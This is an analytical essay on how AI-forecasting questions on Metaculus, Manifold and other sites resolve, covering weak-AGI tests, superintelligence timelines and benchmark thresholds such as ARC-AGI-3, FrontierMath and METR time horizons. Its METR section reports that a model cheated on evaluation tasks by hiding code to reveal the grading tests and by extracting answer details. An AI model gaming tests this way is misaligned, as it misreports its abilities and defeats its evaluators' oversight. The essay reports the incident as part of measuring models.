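A narrower scope makes repeated testing much easier. Judges can compare written answers from the oracle and human experts without knowing which is which, and several people can mark each answer. If three judges decide each of 100 answers by majority, and each is independently wrong 1% of the time, a true oracle passes all 100 about 97% of the time. Staging every football match or operation several times would be much harder.

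But some of the easiest tasks to judge disappear too, such as football, where anyone can see who won. Judges can recognize an answer better than their own only when checking it is easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof that software can verify or a forecast of next month's rainfall. For a question about the long-run effects of a tax, the oracle's correct answer may look wrong to experts who share a mistaken theory. They would then fail the oracle on the questions where its answers are better than theirs, and adding more experts who share the theory wouldn't help.

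### The forecasts

The most recent forecast on casens's question, from 2026, had a median of 28.1 months from 357 forecasters. The middle half of the distribution ran from 8.45 to 117 months. The table lists this and earlier forecasts in months, with the middle half in brackets where Metaculus displayed it.

| Date | Superintelligent AI | Superintelligent oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 42.2 (12.1–141.6) | 19.7 (4.5–119.1) |
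| Early 2025 | – | 19.1 (5.0–97.8) |
| July 2025 | 29.9 (8.2–120) | – |
| October 2025 | 32.6 | 22.4 (5.0–159) |
| November 2025 | – | 21.2 |
| 2026 | 28.1 (8.5–117) | – |

The median forecast for superintelligent AI has fallen by a third since late 2024, when casens's question had 283 forecasters. Some of the fall may come from new forecasters joining rather than earlier ones changing their minds. The spread of forecasts is more striking than the fall. The upper quartile is about 14 times the lower quartile, and in July 2025 Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) still showed a 12% chance of a gap longer than 50 years. No one knows how many forecasters read the definition and how many answered from the title alone.

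The oracle has had the shorter median throughout, which makes sense because answering questions is one of the tasks humans could do in 2021. If both questions set the bar at the best humans, the oracle should never arrive later than the broader superintelligence. The upper quartiles don't fit this, since forecasters in October 2025 gave the oracle a 25% chance of taking more than 159 months, while the corresponding figure for the broader superintelligence in July had been 120 months. Different groups answer the two questions, and Metaculus has no mechanism to make their answers agree.

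The forecast also seems inconsistent with those for AGI. In 2026 the Metaculus medians were September 3, 2027 for weak AGI and November 8, 2030 for the first "general" AI, which has to meet a harder standard. Adding 28.1 months to the first date puts superintelligence in early January 2030, ten months before general AI. That order seems absurd, since a superintelligence is supposed to be able to do any task.

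However, medians don't generally add up like this. They do if a later weak AGI always comes with a longer gap. If the wait for weak AGI and the gap are independent, their sum has a later median, because both distributions have long tails of late outcomes. In that case, a rough calculation from the published quartiles, treating the gap as lognormal, puts superintelligence at around 2032, well after general AI. The truth is probably between these cases, so it is unclear whether the 2026 forecasts are inconsistent.

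A participant in the discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* noticed that older Metaculus forecasts put general AI in 2038, 11 years after weak AI, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. Another participant replied that these forecasts were inconsistent, and that people had pointed this out at least twice without Metaculus forecasters correcting it. Long tails could explain part of a gap that size, but probably not all of it.

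### Who collects after superintelligence?

Forecasting on casens's question closes in 2150, and Metaculus expects to resolve it on January 1, 2200. The oracle question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), closes in 2200 and is due to resolve in 2300. These dates aren't binding, so if superintelligence arrived in 2032 and everyone agreed that it had, an administrator could resolve the question soon afterwards.

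The distant date mostly affects people who expect a long gap, since they will probably be dead before anyone can prove them right. This gives a forecaster who cares about her score a reason to report a shorter gap than she expects. Suppose she believes the 2026 forecast exactly, including its 25% chance of a gap longer than 117 months, but doesn't care about points she would receive after that. As with annulled questions, her best strategy is to leave out the gaps longer than 117 months and rescale the remaining probabilities. She then reports a median of roughly 15 months instead of the 28 she believes.

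Scoring can also push forecasts in the other direction. Metaculus can award points on this question only if the site still exists after superintelligence arrives, and the points matter only if people still want them. Both conditions seem less likely to hold after a very sudden transition than after a slow one. A forecaster who thinks so has a reason to give the shortest gaps less weight, which raises her median. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and many people on Metaculus may report what they think, since the points give them little reason to misreport their views or to spend much time on the question.

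Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, offered a bet on Metaculus's superintelligence question. He would pay $10,000 if the question resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, and the other side would pay him $10,000 in January 2029 if it had not resolved, with both sums adjusted for inflation. An ambiguous resolution would meet neither condition. One person who expected AI to advance quickly declined because a dollar might be worth far less to them after superintelligence, perhaps by orders of magnitude. They compared it to winning a bet that nuclear war was about to start.

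Let *p* be the probability that Grilo has to pay, and *v* the value of a dollar after superintelligence as a fraction of its value without it. The other side should accept only if *p* × *v* is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must exceed 1/(1 + *v*). If money keeps its full value, anyone who puts *p* above 50% should take the bet. If it keeps a tenth of its value, they need to be 91% sure, and if it keeps a hundredth, 99%.

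Grilo replied that the winner could donate the money, which would still do some good after superintelligence. The objector answered that people will have made most of the important decisions about AI safety by the time Metaculus accepts that superintelligence exists, so even a donation would achieve less. Grilo thought it more likely that people refuse the bet because they don't really believe in short timelines. That may be true of some, but a person who is 80% sure and expects money to lose nine-tenths of its value would refuse too, so a refusal is very weak evidence about when someone expects superintelligence.

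Organisers can also reward long-range forecasts without waiting for the event. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, used "reciprocal scoring" for its long-run questions. Forecasters earn a good score by predicting what another group of capable forecasters will say, so organisers can pay them within weeks. If Metaculus applied this method to casens's question, the rewards would not depend on the site still existing in 2200. But if the other group has read only the title, forecasters would earn the most by ignoring the definition too.

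## Metaculus's general AI questions: a list of tests and a vote when they are contested

casens's superintelligence question takes its starting date, the arrival of weak AGI, from another Metaculus question. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters for that date and replaced the idea of general intelligence with four tests. The author is probably Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus.

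Metaculus's weak AGI question (number 3479) originally had a more ambitious title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. In that version, the author conceded that AGI is hard to define precisely. He wanted a definition closer to established benchmarks and accepted that this arguably set a lower bar. In August 2020, Metaculus opened another question (number 5121) about "general AI", without the word "weakly" and with harder tests.

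### Four tests for weak AGI

According to Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a single "unified" system must be able to do all of the following:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande collection. These are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
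- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The system must work from images of the exam pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The criteria describe all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. This overstates a typical person's ability, because three-quarters of students score below the required 75th percentile.

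### What systems had passed by late 2026

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chatbots. In 2001, a program could win the silver medal and $25,000 by fooling half the judges in text conversations (International Herald Tribune, 2001). At a later contest, a program had to fool three of four judges, according to a judge writing in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*. Each judge held two conversations at once, one with a program and one with a person, and could talk about anything. No program had won silver by then.

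Neither rule fits well with the word "reliably". If a program imitates people perfectly, each judge can only guess, and picks the program as the human half the time. The program would convince at least three of four judges only 31% of the time, and at least two of four 69% of the time. It would have to seem more human than the humans do, and be picked by each judge 86% of the time, to win nine times out of ten under the stricter rule.

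OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came fairly close to that in 2025. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego asked people to hold two five-minute text conversations at once, and the participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a human character. At that rate it would convince at least three of four judges about 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 passed this Turing test, but the result probably doesn't meet the criteria. The conversations were short, and the judges were students and paid online volunteers. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, partly because judges at earlier contests had asked Winograd questions. An informed judge could identify many commercial chatbots by asking for something their developers have trained them to refuse. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing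 test)* (2023) describes the Loebner test as the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

For the Winograd schema test, OpenAI reported Winogrande scores of 77.7% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, both below the 90% threshold. Models trained specifically on Winogrande examples have scored above 90%, and the general models of 2026 very probably could too. A resolver would still have to decide whether Winogrande is "robust", because it has been on the internet since 2019 and a model may have seen the answers.

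The score required on the SAT test looks easy to reach by comparison. OpenAI reported a mathematics score of 700 out of 800 for GPT-4, and the question's author gives 600 as the 75th percentile in 2016. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is harder to meet. Old SAT papers are widely available online, so a model trained on the web has probably seen more than ten, and developers rarely publish their training data. A newly written exam would avoid the problem of memorization, but the criteria specify an exam from about 2015 to 2020. A strict resolver could use the ten-exam limit to reject nearly every leading model, even one that scored well above 600.

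Montezuma's Revenge is the only test that every kind of system still seems to fail. The test allows 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at Atari's 60 frames a second. *TopoExplore* (2026) compared a new program for exploring such games with an established one, Go-Explore, using 50 runs of each. The new program reached the last of the 24 rooms in 60% of runs, and Go-Explore did in 62%. The successful runs took a median of 43 million frames (about 199 hours) for the new program and 42 million (about 194 hours) for Go-Explore, nearly twice the limit. The best-known form of Go-Explore also jumps back to saved positions, which standard controls don't allow.

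Language models have the opposite problem. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a minimal prompt and a list of available actions. The model recognized that it should fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined a language model with a trained game controller, but tested it only on the first room, where the only task is to fetch a key and open a door. The system's designers also specified in advance the four locations and one object that mattered.

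GPT-4o was an old model by late 2026, so its failure is weak evidence about newer ones. Developers may have no reason to try. An AI that chose an action every four frames would make 5.4 million decisions in 100 hours. At one cent each, that would cost $54,000, and the result would interest few customers.

### Three models are not one system

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, reportedly claimed that the Atari game was the only test left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he wrote on X that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT.

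The claim overstates the evidence. GPT-3's published score was well below 90%, GPT-4.5 faced an easier Turing test than the one Metaculus administrators described, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how many SAT exams GPT-4 trained on. These objections may be minor if the point is that AI had become much more capable since 2020, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding how the question resolves.

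Even if all three passes were sound, they couldn't be counted together, because three different models achieved them and a single system must pass all four tests, including exploring the 24 rooms. GPT-3, for example, accepted only text, so it couldn't have read the images of an SAT paper.

The word "unified" makes this stricter. The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress aloud while playing a game. This excludes a system that is only "cobbled together" from specialists. Otherwise, a company could put GPT-4.5, a Winograd specialist and a game-playing program behind one chat window and claim to have a weak AGI. Each part would pass its own test, but none could both play the game and discuss it.

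whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, which tests an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, argues that the question seems to have been resolved "in spirit" since 2020. It cites GPT-3, which writes English, and Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays many Atari games. Both showed surprising generality, but neither did the other's task. According to the piece, the question is still open because it requires a unified system to learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours.

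AI agents that write software raise a harder case. An agent could read the rules of the test, write a game-playing program, train it for 90 hours and then report on its progress. The agent would have built the program itself, which is arguably a sign of generality, but the finished system would still consist of a language model and a separate program that plays the game. casens's question explicitly allows sub-agents of this kind. The weak AGI question doesn't mention them, so someone would have to rule on whether such a system qualifies.

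### A harder list for general AI

The general AI question also requires one unified system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its criteria for a parallel market. The system must be able to:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which people can send text, images and audio, and judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine;
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people;
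- score a mean of 90% on a question-and-answer exam by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, covering dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, counting only the system's top answer to each.

The last condition excludes programs that succeed through repetition. If a program has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, at least one of five attempts will be correct 97% of the time, but the program's top-answer score is still 50%.

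Unlike the weak AGI tests, the model car test requires physical assembly, so even a chatbot that converses intelligently can't pass it until someone connects it to a suitable robot. One demonstration is enough, so a robot that assembled the car once and failed the next ten times could still meet the condition.

Metaculus changed the passing requirement for the knowledge exam while forecasting was open. By March 2026, the version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* required only a mean score of 90%, without the earlier minimum of 75% in each subject. The change makes sense if some of the exam's official answers are wrong. If 30% of them were wrong in one subject, a student who answered every question correctly would score only 70% there and fail the old requirement. But the change also makes the test easier, because a system with a mean of 92% and a score of 60% in one subject would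 now pass. Anyone who forecast under the old wording and hasn't updated their forecast has been predicting a slightly different event.

### Who decides a contested case

The weak AGI question can resolve in two ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, or its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could meet them. A developer therefore doesn't have to run the tests. If OpenAI announced that its latest model could explore all 24 rooms within the time limit, and people found the claim credible, the question could resolve without anyone outside the company seeing the model play.

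If people contest a claim, the question's author and two AI experts "chosen in good faith by him" decide by majority vote, so he needs only one of the experts to agree with him. If each expert independently has a 70% chance of agreeing, his view will prevail 91% of the time. With a 50% chance, it will prevail 75% of the time. The criteria don't define what counts as a contested claim. They also don't cover who replaces the author if he is unavailable, which could matter because the question is due to stay open until 2200.

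The vote was still part of the criteria in March 2023, but it may no longer be binding. In its writing guidelines, Metaculus now tells question writers to leave resolution authority to the site's administrators rather than to themselves or other members. This rule clearly applies to new questions, but it is unclear whether it overrides the terms of one from 2020. Administrators might hold the vote and enter its result, or they might decide the case without it. A Resolution Council would be a compromise, since Metaculus can replace unavailable members.

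According to the criteria on Manifold, the general AI question resolves through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a majority vote of the author and two experts, whichever comes first. The author and experts can vote without anyone contesting a claim first, so they could resolve the question even if the developers had said nothing.

Metaculus administrators separately decide whether a demonstration of the two-hour Turing test counts. They must judge that the test was well designed, and they may accept one that is "sufficiently similar" to the test described. They could reject a company's claim because the judges were inexperienced or the human participants gave lazy answers. This seems sensible, since a company testing its own product has an incentive to choose weak judges. But the author's committee could vote that the same system meets the criteria, and the wording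 doesn't establish whose decision would stand if the administrators disagreed.

### Changing the rules and correcting the answer

Metaculus has general rules for unclear questions. Administrators consider whether a clarification would be fair to people who have already forecast. They regard one as most appropriate in three situations:

- the question has not been open long;
- its criteria conflict with one another;
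- the new wording adds detail without substantially changing the meaning.

The weak AGI question has been open since January 2020, so the first reason no longer applies. An administrator could still specify how long a Loebner-type conversation must last, because the criteria give no length. Dropping the limit on SAT exams would be harder to justify as a clarification, because systems that the current wording excludes could then qualify.

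Administrators can annul a question if an unstated assumption fails. The weak AGI question, for example, relies on the assumption that someone can find out how many SAT exams a system trained on. If a model passed everything else and its developer refused to disclose this, administrators could wait for another model, accept the developer's statement or annul the question. Waiting seems the most likely choice, because a question about a date can stay open until some system clearly qualifies. At least one simpler AI question has ended early through annulment. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that this happened to a 2025 question about an AI placing a Starbucks order.

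Metaculus can reverse resolutions that were wrong "given the information available at the time", but this wording could let a resolution based on a false claim stand. Suppose a developer says that its system meets the criteria, everyone finds the statement credible, and the question resolves. A year later, independent testers find that the system can't get past the tenth room. The criteria required a credible statement, and the developer's was credible at the time, so the original answer arguably wasn't an error. Administrators would probably want to change it anyway, but forecasters who had gained points could object with some justification.

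The weak AGI question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, not the date of the vote. If a company described a model in March 2027 and the panel approved it in November, the question would resolve to March, so a long dispute would delay forecasters' scores without changing the answer. Metaculus can also move the closing time back to a point before the answer was known, in which case forecasters receive no points for the months in between.

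### When a test disappears

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) asked when a program would win silver by passing the contest's Turing test. Only five people forecast, and their median was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" on March 14, 2025.

Metaculus presumably chose "Ambiguous" because nobody had held the contest since 2019. It uses that label when, among other things, a source that should have supplied the answer no longer exists. But forecasters could also put probability on dates after 2100, where the question's range ended. If the contest is gone for good, it will not award a silver medal before then, so "later than 2100" was arguably correct. The five forecasters had given that outcome a combined probability of only 0.5%. Someone who had foreseen the end of the contest and put all their probability on "later than 2100" would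 have received no points, because Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous questions.

The weak AGI question can still be resolved without the Loebner Prize because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver. Unless a question rules it out, administrators try to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent. An organizer could recruit four judges and follow the old format. But in the original contest, organizers with no product to promote chose the judges and the human participants. Without them, each developer can design its own version, and Metaculus has to decide afterwards whether it was close enough to the original.

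For its Atari test, the weak AGI question refers readers to Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), which closed to forecasts in August 2018. Its 90 forecasters expected success by June 2019. Seven years after that date, the specialist programs in *TopoExplore* still typically needed about twice the 100 hours that the weak AGI question allows.

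### Does passing the tests make an AI general?

Critics of these questions point out that a system could pass every test without being general. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might still satisfy the general AI question. When the Metaculus question resolves, the market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that satisfied it AGI. A handful of traders gave a 76% chance that the creator won't feel comfortable doing so.

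The objection has a reasonable basis because, as osmarks argued about IQ, a high score is much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's. Developers can also train for the specific tests, since the list is public. A company that wanted the title of first weak AGI could spend a year on one Atari game without fixing the system's other weaknesses.

The tests can also exclude a general system for reasons that reveal little about its intelligence. An AI that could do nearly any office job might fail the weak AGI question because its training data included 12 SAT papers, because it refused to pretend to be human, or because nobody asked it to play the game. By late 2026 this looks like the more pressing problem for the weak AGI question, since some of the remaining obstacles to a Yes are procedural.

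Most readers never see these details. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast about the four tests under a headline about human-like AI, without the word "weak". Even articles about the criteria can get them wrong. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) described the remaining test as an old Atari game "such as Breakout or Space Invaders". AI programs mastered both about a decade ago, so a reader would wonder why the question was still open. Metaculus's guidelines require that titles not mislead people about when a question might resolve. Adding "weakly" to the title helped, but "general" still suggests much more than four tests can establish.

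The lists have the advantage of leaving far less to anyone's discretion than the alternatives do. The guidelines recommend tight criteria so that people have little to argue about afterwards. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied instead on agreement among "industry experts". One trader, who had no way to predict what an unnamed group would say, refused to bet on those terms on the grounds that such experts are biased. Another could point to specific obstacles, and bet No because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" requirement.

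The defence holds for the numbers in the weak AGI question, such as 24 rooms, 100 hours and 90%. It is weaker for "reliably", "robust", "unified" and "credible", because someone has to judge whether a program meets them. Still, the tests narrow the disagreement. Two people with opposite views of machine intelligence can agree that a program reached only 20 rooms, and can argue fairly productively about whether five minutes is long enough for a Turing test, though they would probably make no progress on whether the program was "really" intelligent.

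### The forecasts

By the latest Metaculus forecast, in 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast on the weak AGI question and 1,900 on the general AI question. The table compares the latest medians with earlier ones from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), Anthony's question, Longterm Wiki and a Metaculus listing from June 2026. The middle half of each distribution is in brackets where available.

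| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | – |
| Latest, 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

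The median date for general AI shifted later by more than three years during 2025, and most of that shift has since reversed. The gap between the two medians has narrowed from about 68 months in October 2025 to 38 months in the latest forecast.

In March 2026, Mollick reportedly remarked that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, although AI had improved enormously in between. Blockchain.News traces the observation to a post by Stefan Schubert. The two facts are compatible, because forecasters might have expected faster progress, or they might have read the criteria more closely and realized that nobody was preparing to run the tests. In the second case, the later date reflects when forecasters expect someone to test an AI on Montezuma's Revenge and how they expect Metaculus's administrators to handle the question, more than how fast they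 expect AI to improve.

The latest forecast also gives weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving before September 23, 2026, although that date had passed by early October and the question was still open. Some of that probability may come from people who haven't updated their forecasts. But the question resolves to the date when someone first described the winning system, so a forecaster who thinks that an existing model could already pass all four tests, and that somebody will eventually prove it, should put some probability on past dates.

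## Benchmark scores as thresholds: ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and task horizons

Metaculus's weak AGI question combines four tests, and nobody has arranged to run all of them on one system. A question about a single benchmark (a standard test for AI) avoids that problem if an organization already runs the test and publishes scores, because the resolver only has to look up a number.

*What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. The rules specify the publisher's dashboard, the column to read and the time to read it, about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on that date, so two people who followed them would almost certainly record the same number.

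That number still depends on choices the question doesn't specify. A benchmark can have several editions, and both public and secret problems. The tester chooses how much to spend and which harness to use (the software around the model, such as its tools and memory handling). Someone must decide what to do when a model cheats, and a question about beating humans needs a human score. Good Judgment Open leaves most of this to the publisher. That works unless the publisher changes its methods or reports two scores.

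Spending limits have already caused confusion. On a Manifold market about reaching 85% on the original ARC-AGI test, one trader argued for No even though OpenAI's o3 had passed 85%, because the run cost far more than the rules allowed.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its third test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games on a colored grid. The player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a contest. It does not put scores from the public games on its official leaderboard, because those games are easier and developers can study them.

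ARC Prize scores each level of a game by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so an AI that finishes only the first four of five levels can't score above 67% on that game. An AI that finishes every level but takes 8.5% more actions than the baseline on each scores about 85%, so a score of 85% does not mean that an AI solved 85% of the games.

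Suppose someone had asked in April 2026, "Will an AI score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027?" The best model then scored 0.5%. On September 3, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the scores depended heavily on the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
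|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had asked for these two features in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Without them, the model had to work out each game again after every move.

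This may also explain why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. A model that can't reason privately has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness preserves.

ARC Prize has good reason to distrust harnesses. It hired researchers to build some using three of the public games, then tried them on the others. In one game, a harness raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had built their own understanding of certain games into the software. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore states that official scores will use no harness.

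That objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which supplies general-purpose memory and no game strategies. Human players can also remember what they were thinking one move ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. For a question about what AI can do, 99.9% seems the better figure. But a question that specifies only "score on ARC-AGI-3" doesn't establish which figure counts, and ARC Prize now lists both on its leaderboard.

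| Rule in the question | Astra's score | At least 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score ARC Prize has verified | 99.9% | Yes |
| Highest score on the Standard harness | 62.7% | No |
| Highest score from a run under $10,000 | None | No |

The last rule could plausibly apply. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits the display to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and each of Astra's 12 runs cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize still refers readers to the leaderboard for Astra's results, so the note is probably out of date or applies only to the older tests, but a trader who had bet No would certainly cite it.

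Journalists also missed the distinction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and includes TNW's own launch coverage among them. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

A lower threshold would have avoided the harness dispute, though not every dispute. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* accepts only scores on the verified leaderboard, and Astra scores above 50% on both harnesses. But ARC Prize changed its scoring rules after the market opened. The market's creator adopted the new rules, which are more generous, because the data needed to apply the old ones wasn't public.

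### Which humans set the baseline?

Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* resolves Yes if any model matches or beats the human baseline in the evaluation by the benchmark's creators. One trader thought a Yes almost impossible because the baseline was "literally 100%". Another sold a No position after ARC Prize updated the baseline.

Astra's results support both answers. Its best score, 99.9%, is just under 100%. But ARC Prize reports that Astra surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, using fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, wrote on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Since the market relies on the creators' evaluation, the case for Yes is stronger, although the word "effectively" leaves room for dispute.

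The 100% baseline is also far above an ordinary person's score. ARC Prize calculates it only from people who completed a given level, so those who gave up don't lower it. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. By that standard, Astra's 62.7% on the harder semi-private games is better than the average person's performance.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games has a similarly narrow meaning. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. A game that only 20% of the public can solve has a 62% chance of passing that check, and one that only 10% can solve has a 26% chance. Many of the games were easier, with six or more people solving them, but the collection may still include some that most people can't solve.

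Critics had made this point about the previous test, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the test's human baseline at around 50% and argues that, because tasks were kept if at least two people solved them, some stayed in by luck. An AI could then score far above the typical human on a test that supposedly measures only up to the human level.

### FrontierMath's corrected problems

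FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems published by Epoch AI, a research organization. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update of June 12 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and removed 7, leaving 43.

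A forecasting question might ask, "Will an AI score at least 85% on FrontierMath Tier 4 before July 2026?" Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing company's blog post, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 88% on the corrected set, apparently about ten points more than on the old one. If those figures are right, the answer is Yes on the corrected set and No on the old one. Someone writing the question in January would have had no reason to specify an edition. Insisting on the original would be awkward anyway, because it would mean marking models against answers that Epoch knows are wrong.

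Removing problems from a benchmark can push a model over a threshold even if the model solves no new ones. Epoch keeps two Tier 4 problems public and scores models on the rest, of which there were 48 in the old set and 41 in the new. A model with 36 correct answers would have scored 75% on the old set. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, the same 36 answers would now give it 88%.

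Metaculus annulled the FrontierMath Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a question that covers several tests up to September 2026. The most likely reason is the change of problem set. Annulment seems fair to people who had forecast scores on the old problems, although the benchmark was still in use.

Smaller changes had affected the scores before then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the number of tokens (pieces of text) models could use was increased tenfold in November 2025. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems and revised scores it had already published. Each problem was worth about two points, so if a question was resolved in December because a score narrowly missed the threshold, its answer could have been wrong by February.

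Network failures can also lower a score. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch's procedure generally marked these as wrong. The model's 2% score could have been up to 17 percentage points too low. Companies' own figures may not be comparable with Epoch's. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, ran its early evaluations without Epoch's involvement and on a different selection of problems. A forecasting question should therefore specify whose run counts.

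### METR's three answers for one model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR uses a suite of software tasks, and in June 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of them. In one case it hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted source code containing details of the expected answer.

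METR (2026) published a separate estimate for each way of treating these attempts. The last column shows how the question "Will METR estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 24 hours or more?" would resolve under each estimate.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | At least 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes |
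| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

No is the most defensible answer because METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That method may understate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for reading the answers. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a high estimate, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

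METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If the question had required a robust estimate of at least 24 hours, it couldn't resolve Yes on this evidence. All three figures would meet a 10-hour threshold, so METR's warning would be the only obstacle to a Yes. A question writer who wants to use METR's number should specify the standard method and whether a figure counts if METR doesn't consider it robust. The standard method's interval includes 24 hours, so even a clear No under the rules is weak evidence about whether the model's true horizon is above or below that threshold.

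METR adds that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. Its post also needed OpenAI's approval, because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on that information. A forecasting question that relies on an outside evaluator can therefore still depend on whether the developer lets the evaluator publish.

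### Metaculus's question on ARC-AGI-2

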